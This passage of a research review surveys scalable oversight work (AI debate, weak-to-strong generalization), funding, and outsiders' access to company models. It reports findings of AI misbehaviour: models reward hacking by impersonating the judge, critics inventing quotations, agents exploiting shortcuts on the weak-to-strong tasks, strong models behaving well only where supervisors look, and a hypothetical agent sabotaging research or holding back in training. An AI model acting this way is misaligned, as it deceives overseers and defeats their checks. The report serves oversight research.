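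Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and her colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only about 28% of judgments were that confident. A company using human judges could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to experts, though this would not catch confident mistakes.

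These results can carry over to superhuman systems only if exposing a lie remains easier for a skilled debater than telling a convincing one. The experiments so far support this up to the level of Claude Opus 4.5, on questions with a known answer that someone could explain in a few hundred words. They don't show what would happen if a debater had trained for a long time to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

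### Debate with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so researchers have tested them on many more debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal asked whether a weaker model could tell if a stronger model's answer was correct. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model judged it. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. None of the tasks had hidden information.

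The researchers scored the judge by averaging how well it recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised incorrect ones. The table shows how much higher this score was with debate than with consultancy.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14 points |
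| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1 point, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | none |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The judge from the gpt-oss pair did not check consistently. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had verified the solution itself in 82% of cases after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference for any pair.

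Debate helped the three most capable pairs, which is a good sign for stronger models. But the study had only five pairs, and the two most capable also did a different task. The debate researchers recommended that anyone who wants to use the method first check whether both conditions hold for their own models and tasks.

Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several other models barely changed. The stronger judges may have already known most of the facts, so debate could add little, while the smallest may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Larger panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. When copies of one model discussed a case, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they abandoned correct answers more often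 than incorrect ones.

Such studies are hard to compare because they use different tasks and baselines. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a common way to test oversight protocols. Other researchers have tried to reduce the judge's work. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The results favoured this over debate, especially when the judge was much weaker than the systems it supervised. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique of a critique is easier than judging the original critique, and found encouraging evidence with both people and models. This approach depends on each further level being easier to judge than the last. An obfuscated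 argument might make it fail, because a critic who cannot locate the flaw gives the next critic nothing specific to check.

### Google DeepMind's test of debate in training

Most outside experiments test whether debate helps a judge reach a verdict. The original proposal was to train models on those verdicts, which is harder because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. Google DeepMind tested this on a larger model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used an answer key only to measure the results.

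Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

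The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This figure uses the formula for performance gap recovered (PGR), but its baseline is a model trained without a critic, so it isn't comparable with the PGR of a weak-to-strong experiment. The two-point gain is small. The debate-trained model also kept its accuracy as training continued, which matters more because a company without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

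The result supports the idea of debate, but the method needs a lot of adjustment. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other player of misreading the problem.

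An open-weight experiment from the same year had a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others trained a Qwen model in a similar way and found that its accuracy rose, but that the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems in that experiment, which led Wells and others to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. If so, outsiders might get closer to Google DeepMind's result by using harder problems, without a frontier model. But they can't replicate it exactly, because the company also used its own dataset and training algorithm.

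The finding about rebuttals did not fully carry over either. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that rebuttals added nothing when a judge was only giving verdicts, and warned against assuming the same for training. Google DeepMind also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with its ordinary judge, but when it weakened the judge, a rebuttal made training more robust. An outside group that dropped rebuttals to save money could therefore have lost a useful tool in the case that matters most, where the judge is far weaker than the model.

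Even this test did not use a frontier model, since Google had already released the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its mathematics problems also have definite answers, unlike most of the work for which companies need scalable oversight. Kenton and colleagues' experiment used an ordinary critic, so it provides little evidence on whether prover-estimator debate would work in practice.

### Weak-to-strong results on small models

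Academic work on weak-to-strong generalization started from a company result. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. According to Huang and colleagues, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It was much better than its supervisor but well below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels.

Some university researchers repeated the basic design with smaller models almost immediately. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the supervisor on a set of science questions by combining several weak models. They either trained each model on a different sample of the data or had each new model focus on the previous models' mistakes. This can only help if the supervisors make different mistakes, because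 combining them preserves any misconception they all share, as human supervisors sometimes do.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which had Chinese state funding, examined one way weak-to-strong generalization could fail: a strong model might behave well on the questions its weak supervisor understands and badly on those the supervisor does not, so the supervisor would see only the good behaviour. The researchers found signs of this, and found that it could get worse as the gap between the two models grew. If that pattern continues, success with a pair of similar models would be a poor guide to how well people could supervise a superhuman one. Other academics, including Moses Charikar, Hunter Lang and Seamus Somerstep, worked on theories of why weak-to-strong generalization happens, which would help in judging which small-model results to trust.

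#### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project is the most direct test of whether small-model results carry over. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two open-weight models, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

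A university group could have afforded this project, and would probably have concluded that the problem was close to solved, at least for this task. But when the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, only the best method worked on both. The other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much poorer there.

Anthropic's researchers then tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, then combines the supervisor's labels with the strong model's own guesses. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

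The researchers made only one attempt, using a method other than the one that had scored 0.97. They suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because they asked it to choose between A and B in a single word, without letting it reason first. A better version might still work, but the result shows why a high PGR on small models should not count as a solution. A method can carry over only if the stronger model's guesses have the same useful structure that the method exploited in the small model, and only someone with access to the stronger model can check this.

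The agents also found ways to cheat in the small-model experiments. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. Others identified which model had written each piece of code and used that to guess whether the code was right. Outside researchers can cheaply repeat open-weight experiments with new data, which is one of the best ways to catch such tricks. Burns and colleagues had asked for a different test of robustness, in which a reward model trained on weak labels has to hold up when another model is optimized to score highly on it. A high PGR on a fixed set of questions doesn't show that a reward model would pass that test.

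### Predicting oversight of stronger models

Researchers without a frontier model can also measure how oversight changes across a range of weaker ones and extrapolate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this at MIT in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one model tries to oversee another. They gave every model a general rating on Elo, the scale used in chess, and studied how its skill in each game depended on that rating. Skill rose roughly in a straight line between two plateaus, one for models too weak to play and another for models with nothing more to gain.

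They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points between the overseer and the model to be overseen, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

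A 400-point gap is large; in chess, a player with that advantage can expect to take about 91% of the points. Debate did far better than the others but still failed almost half the time. Success rates fall further when the overseen model is stronger.

These estimates depend on whether models beyond the tested range follow the same lines and whether the games resemble real oversight. Finding a hidden backdoor is close to a task companies already face, while Mafia is a more distant comparison. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the general trend, since weaker judges were easier to deceive, but it did not test the rates themselves.

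The results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* look more encouraging. Debate made Gemini 3 Flash a much better judge, even though it could solve only 12.5% of the visual puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let both debaters argue for what they believed, while Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer defeats an opponent. Debate can help a weak judge when the critic is honest, even if a dishonest critic would still mislead that judge.

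### Who paid for the results

Most of the work had a mix of contributors and funders, so it is difficult to credit a result to one programme. The table lists the support and access researchers had for the main results.

| Work | Researchers and support | Access used |
|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debate theory | Google DeepMind and UK AISI staff, with university researchers, one on a Coefficient Giving grant | None needed |
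| Michael and colleagues, human debates | New York University; Bowman was also at Anthropic | API for the GPT-4 debates |
| Carro and colleagues, human and AI judges | Mostly Argentine universities; a Brazilian AI governance centre and the Kairos Pathfinder Program; Anthropic API credits | API and open-weight models |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Palaestra Research and an independent researcher; Coefficient Giving; API credits from the company Thinking Machines | API and open-weight models |
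| Kenton and colleagues, debate training | Google DeepMind staff | Company model and training system |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, weak-to-strong research | Anthropic staff, partly through its Fellows Program | Open-weight models, then company training |

Of the three funders, Coefficient Giving has the clearest connection to these findings. Its grants supported the most useful test of when debate helps AI judges, as well as one of the researchers who repaired the debate theorem. Bowman also received a grant from its earlier call, but he works at Anthropic, so his debate research is partly a company collaboration. Without support from any of the three funders, Carro and her colleagues ran one of the largest human studies of debate using small grants and donated API credits.

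The contribution of the Superalignment Fast Grants is harder to identify. Sang and colleagues published their weak-to-strong paper in February 2024, the month applications closed, so OpenAI's grants could not have funded it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* followed in June with funding from elsewhere. Evidently, at least some academics would have taken up the subject without the grants once OpenAI published its method, though the grants may have allowed others to join them or work on it for longer.

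The Alignment Project has had less time, and some of its first projects may not report their main results until 2028. Dirk Bergemann, one of its grant recipients, has published work with colleagues on how to give AI systems incentives to be honest and obedient when nobody knows their preferences or abilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites this work as relevant to debate.

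## What needs a company's models and systems, and who gets them

A researcher with a grant can rent computers, buy API credits and download open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed ones. This is enough for much of the research on debate and weak-to-strong generalization, but testing a method in a company's own training, studying a model before its release or reading the company's records requires the company's cooperation. AI companies give some outsiders deeper access, mostly evaluators who spend a few days or weeks checking for dangers. Researchers developing new oversight methods rarely get it.

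### What public access cannot settle

Nobody can be sure that an oversight method works on a frontier model without using it to train one. Anthropic's weak-to-strong method did well on small open-weight models but gave no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4, and only the company could have discovered this. In a more successful experiment, reported later in 2026, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the alignment failures of a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score on safety tests and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72% of it.

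In the Sonnet 4 experiment, the researchers tried only once to transfer a finished method from small models. Sonnet 5 could develop its method directly on Opus 4.8 and drop whatever failed. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that an outside group would gain little by persuading a company to try its method once. The group would need to find out why the method failed and try again, as employees can.

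A company also has to know what it would give up by using a method. Customers may not accept a safer model that is worse at coding, and a method that needs twice as much computing power may delay the next model. Outsiders can measure the extra computing on an open-weight model, but they don't know what else the company could have done with it. Sonnet 5's best solution used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic called it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure needs about 30 million. Only someone who knows the size of that procedure could make this comparison.

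Even Anthropic did not fully measure the side effects. It rejected solutions that damaged abilities it had chosen in advance, but the ones it accepted may have damaged others. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An outside group could run a small version of that test on an open-weight model, but the result might depend on which tasks the company uses and how long it trains.

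Most outsiders also lack access to unreleased models. By the time they can use a model, the company has trained it to refuse some requests and added filters and usage limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that these safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically significant result. Companies also use some unreleased models internally, so researchers who test an oversight method only on released models may never try it on the models that most need supervision.

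Finally, companies have records of which data they used for training, who rated the model's answers and what went wrong when people used it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to such information about a model's development and use "outside-the-box". If the records showed that a company had recruited an unrepresentative group of raters, for example, outsiders would know which biases to look for. The company's own test results would also help them focus on what it had missed.

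OpenAI's Alignment Oversight team trains later models on a record of the times when people intervened to correct a model. An academic could invent a way to train on such a record without teaching the model what its overseers fail to notice. But the academic would have to test the method on interventions that were made up or newly collected, which might differ from OpenAI's.

### Why questioning a model is often not enough

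Casper and colleagues wrote about audits, in which outsiders check whether a system is safe, but much of their argument also applies to oversight research. An auditor with only black-box access can't try every possible input, so the results depend on guesses about which ones matter. The auditor can easily miss a backdoor, for instance, which makes a model behave badly only after a particular trigger. The auditor also can't tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

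One of their examples is a model that might change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with black-box access can collect cases in which the model does not do this, but it might still do so in other cases. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to users' politics.

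Debate researchers would like to do something similar to check honesty. If a classifier could detect from a debater's activations that the debater was arguing for something it represented as false, a judge would not have to rely on the arguments alone. Casper and colleagues say techniques for finding such representations are promising but imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, is more favourable to black-box access. It considers such access the minimum for an informative audit, and says that AI systems suit this kind of testing well because an auditor can easily query them repeatedly and see the same outputs users would get. The approach also works on any type of system and carries less risk than deeper access. These advantages matter for sandwiching experiments, in which people work with a model through chat.

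The practical value of white-box methods is also in some doubt. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy wrote that researchers had found few cases where interpretability methods did better than black-box ones, though it still gave priority to practical applications of white-box techniques. Its doubt was only about interpretability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to retrain models, because a little fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that a company has tried to remove. Retraining matters even more for oversight research, which often aims to produce a better way to train models.

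Black-box access has also become more informative now that models write out their reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues classify reading this raw chain of thought as black-box access, and it can help an evaluator tell whether a model was unable to do a task or refused to. If this reasoning keeps becoming less reliable, as Pachocki expects, outsiders may soon lose this advantage.

### What each level of access permits

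*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues instead call fine-tuning grey-box access if outsiders can only supply their own data, and white-box access if they can also choose the loss function, which defines what training rewards or penalises. This distinction matters for debate, where training has to set two players against each other. With a service that only accepts examples of good answers, a researcher could train a model to imitate a debater but not to compete as one.

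The table shows which oversight questions each level of access can help to answer.

| Access | What a researcher can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Whether a released model's arguments and critiques help a judge | Whether training on the judge's verdicts would make the model more accurate or only more persuasive |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Whether a closed model can learn from a weak supervisor's labels | What changed inside the model, and whether methods with a different loss function would work |
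| Open weights | Whether a complete training method works on a strong model, and how it changes the model's internals | Whether it works with a company's own data and training procedure |
| White-box access to a closed model | Whether a frontier model's internals are consistent with what it tells its overseer | How the company trained it, unless the company also shares its records |
| Work inside the company | Whether a method works in production and on unreleased models, and what it costs | Whether researchers with no stake in the company would reach the same conclusion |

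*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that each developer still decides how much access outsiders get to its closed models, and that this access is often limited to the API. Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can see the probabilities of a model's output words may be able to work out the model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works with several companies could accidentally pass one company's knowledge to another. Supervising visitors also takes up staff time.

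Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level they already accept. They argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to share a company's knowledge, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. Their proposals include an API that runs a researcher's analysis on the model while the weights stay on the company's servers, and a mock model on which researchers develop an experiment before the company runs it on the real one. The mock model could suit oversight research, since an academic group could fix most of its mistakes there. The group would probably still need several runs on the real model, given how many attempts Sonnet 5 made on Opus 4.8.

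Researchers could also work in a secure room at the company. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site evaluation as the preferred format but currently unfeasible, and turns to ways of making remote evaluation secure. Charnock and colleagues say that secure enclaves, protected computing environments that hide each side's data from the other, still require everyone involved to be online at once. They also expect that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

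### Credits and fellowships

Most programmes for independent researchers lower the price of public access but don't provide deeper access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of API credits. The credits work on any publicly available model, but they expire after a year, and OpenAI reviews applications only every three months. At the rate OpenAI's median researcher was using models in August 2026, valued at API prices, $1,000 would last less than two days. It could still pay for a student's first experiments with debate.

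Recipients must also follow OpenAI's usage policies, which can be difficult for safety researchers because they sometimes need to make a model misbehave. Anyone who has been warned or lost access can appeal if they think OpenAI made a mistake. An employee studying the same behaviour doesn't depend on a public account.

Grants can provide much more computing power, but a funder can only buy the access that companies sell. Open Philanthropy did not mention access to companies' internal systems in its call. Applicants to the Alignment Project could ask for dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety reasons, according to UK AISI's clarification document. That would let a university train a large open-weight model in a protected environment, but not Claude or GPT.

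UK AISI tells job applicants that its staff have "priority access to top models", but it does not list this among the benefits for grantees. Staff who advise grantees may be able to warn them that an idea is unlikely to work on newer models, though how much they can say presumably depends on the institute's agreements with the companies.

#### Anthropic's fellowship

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outsiders to do four months of full-time research with a mentor from the company. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* puts the computing budget at about $15,000 a month, or $60,000 in total. The monthly computing budget is more than twice that of OpenAI's Fast Grants fellowships.

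Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs. The same restriction appears in Anthropic's advertisement, and the company says it uses open-weight models for all fellows' projects. But fellows work with people who have deeper access. The *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project, for example, was partly a fellowship project and included the test on Sonnet 4. A professor with a larger grant but no collaborator at a company would have had to stop after the open-weight experiments.

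#### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's newer programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, has a similar limit. OpenAI provides API credits but says that fellows "will not have internal system access". The fellowship is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor from the company, and they can work in Berkeley or remotely. OpenAI expects each of them to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

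Agentic oversight, or supervising AI systems that act on their own, is the programme's priority area closest to scalable oversight. A fellow could use public models to build a test for systems that monitor coding agents. A mentor could say, as far as confidentiality allows, whether the failures in the test resemble those inside OpenAI. But the fellow could not search the company's records for failures that nobody had thought to mention. The fellow also could not see what happens when OpenAI trains its next model with a new monitor.

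Such a fellowship could replace some in-house research that needs only public models and good advice, but not the part of Superalignment's work that depended on OpenAI's own models and computing power. Less than five months is also short for research that takes more than one attempt. Anthropic's fellows work under much the same restrictions, so the lack of internal access isn't evidence that OpenAI is unusually closed.

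### Who gets deeper access

The clearest exceptions are evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored AI, and no university can buy this access or information with a grant.

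Deep access has helped outsiders find problems that companies had missed. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with staff available to answer questions. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. In October 2026, METR also reported that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had used access that ordinary API users do not have to find gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

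These reviews support the view that outsiders can notice what employees overlook, but outsiders could conduct them only with the companies' agreement. Testing a company's monitoring is also different from inventing a better way to supervise models. METR says it uses company-provided access and tokens (units of model use) for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it has some freedom to do both.

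Outside evaluators often have little time with a model. They had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones. Two Anthropic researchers needed seven days to adjust existing weak-to-strong methods for small models, so even 20 business days would be little time to develop a new method on a frontier model.

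The code may persuade companies to give outsiders more access, because signatories agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access might be suitable when a model's abilities have greatly increased or when the decision to release it depends on the results. But these commitments concern evaluations for dangerous capabilities, so a professor with a promising debate protocol would benefit only indirectly, for example if a company built a secure research API for evaluators and later let others use it.

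### How far open-weight models close the gap

The main question about open-weight models is whether they are similar enough to the models companies need to supervise. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

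Other estimates of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, about the same difference in ability as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI estimated the lag on these tasks at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

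A few months is a short time in academic research. A researcher who began a one-year project today could probably finish it using an open-weight model that is better than today's best public closed model. Outsiders can therefore study most effects of greater capability fairly soon after companies first see them. The delay matters more when a company is about to rely on a method and needs to know within weeks whether it works.

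Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. Comparisons with public closed models also leave out anything companies have not released. Even a modest lag can matter for oversight, because people generally find longer tasks harder to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

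Model size is a more practical obstacle. Raschka's page lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, about 275 times as many as the student model in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need 2.2 terabytes of memory, and ordinary retraining needs several times more. Most academic groups will therefore keep using much smaller models unless a funder pays for a lot of computing.

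Two models with the same score can also respond differently to the same method if their developers trained them differently. A company would have much better reason to try a method that had worked on Kimi, Ergo and several other large models than one that had worked only on a four-billion-parameter model. It would still need to run its own test, but it would be less likely to waste the computing power.

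Open-weight models are least helpful for questions about training records. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Some releases are more complete, such as a Swiss public consortium's model, which came with its weights, data and training code. Researchers can trace that model's behaviour back to the data that caused it, but they can't use it to find out what OpenAI's raters got wrong or how often Anthropic's staff had to stop an agent.

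## Whether outside results and researchers reach the companies

Outside research can replace a company team's work only if the people who train models use it. AI companies cite outside oversight research and use outsiders' tests, but there seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has trained a released model with debate or weak-to-strong generalization. So far, it is easier to find examples of outside researchers joining a company than of a company using outside oversight methods in production.

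### Published methods

Google DeepMind's debate training experiment is the clearest case of a company building on outside research. Kenton and colleagues discuss the human debates at New York University, the debaters that Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. But the original idea of debate came from OpenAI, and citing this outside work doesn't show that it affected the design of Google DeepMind's experiment.

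Kenton and colleagues also cite *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, by Arcadia Alignment, a London team of eight within Arcadia Impact. The work was meant to help researchers find problems in a debate protocol before they pay for a training run. It imitates training more cheaply by having a model write several arguments and keeping the best one. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Arcadia team found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little. In Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs, however, a critic that was not trained was no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic was essential. The set-ups differ, so both results may be right, but a company that had relied on the cheaper experiment might have left out the critic training that its own runs needed.

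Longer training and more complicated software could also discourage a company from using debate. Google DeepMind's debate training made the software more complicated and needed more steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because half of each batch trained the critic instead of the model that solves problems. But the company would keep only the problem-solving model after training, so debate would not make each answer to a customer more expensive. In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues expect companies to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, and hope that debate can make those judges more accurate. They present this as a direction for research, and next want to try debate on tasks without a clear right answer.

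Weak-to-strong generalization is no further along. In 2023, Burns and colleagues thought it could be a key ingredient in aligning the first model able to automate alignment research. The closest documented attempt to use it on a production model is Anthropic's single trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no clear benefit. Companies don't publish their full training procedures, so one could be using either method without disclosing it.

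OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra, a released model, for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, which takes a lot of computing power. This monitoring is scalable oversight in the broad sense, but OpenAI modelled it on its own internal system, so it isn't an example of a company adopting an outside method.

Published methods may soon get a first trial more easily. In a 2026 project, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature and mostly chose published methods and improved them. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Company staff also write some of this literature, so the project doesn't clearly show outside influence. It was also an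 experiment, and customers received a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through Anthropic's usual training instead.

However, if AI agents can read papers and test the methods in them, an outside researcher no longer needs to persuade an employee to spend a month on a trial. That would weaken the argument that outside results go unused once the employees who would have championed them leave. Staff would still have to decide whether to put a successful method into production.

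### Tests and datasets

A company can run an outside test without changing how it trains its models, so outside tests reach companies more easily than outside training methods do. Anthropic typically used three to five public benchmarks for each of the ten alignment failures, such as ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens for privacy violations. It credits researchers "at Anthropic and elsewhere" with developing such tools. Wen and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong project also relied on public datasets, including HelpSteer2 for training and RewardBench 2 for testing.

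Public tests become less informative once a company trains against them. Anthropic's agents were trying to raise scores on these benchmarks, and a higher score might have meant only that a model had learned the test, so Anthropic also checked the results on benchmarks it had hidden from the agents. A grantee who builds a new test might make it more useful by keeping some questions private.

Outsiders' tests also inform companies' judgements about released models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that METR's testing supported its own view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research. Transformer's coverage of the GPT-6 Astra system card also reports findings from UK AISI's tests of that model. Such tests don't give the company a better way to supervise its models, and METR's result agreed with what Anthropic already believed. A test that made a company delay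 a release or retrain a model would be much stronger evidence of influence.

### Joint projects

Joint papers have put outside theorists in contact with people who train models. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, who worked with outsiders on prover-estimator debate, also took part in the company's training experiment. But the company has not applied this newer protocol even to a research model, probably because nobody has found a practical way to train the estimator.

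Resolution's founders say much the same of theoretical research in general, writing that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected frontier models. They had a reason to stress other groups' failures, because they were explaining why the field needed a larger organisation, but several of them had spent years working on alignment theory themselves.

Fellowships produce results that companies use more directly. Anthropic fellows did part of the work on the project that led to the trial on Sonnet 4. But Anthropic's mentors pitch the ideas, which fellows then choose from and shape, so the results reach the company because its staff already wanted them. This shows that outsiders can do work a company needs, but not that a company will take up an idea it did not ask for.

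### The debate safety case

A government might get companies to use theoretical research by asking them to justify their safety claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI, describes what such a justification could look like for debate. In its example, a company uses an AI agent to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

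To prevent this, the company would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it is in use. It would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. The company would then have to defend four claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence the company would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as they can | A proof that good players can exist at a realistic cost; signs that training has levelled off | No reliable way to show that the models did not hold back |
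| Models that play well are wrong only in a small share of cases | A proof about the protocol; trials of human judges | Whether real arguments are stable; how often judges share the same mistake |
| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Records of frequent further training on the agent's actual work | Does not work where a few mistakes could do great harm |
| The company can tolerate the remaining errors | Estimates of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage spread over a long period |

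The last claim is partly arithmetic. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate will take about ten bad ones. If successful sabotage needs 100 bad actions, the company has a wide margin, but if three false statements in a paper are enough, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chooses each error to do as much damage as possible. Resetting the datacentre is supposed to stop bad actions from accumulating between runs.

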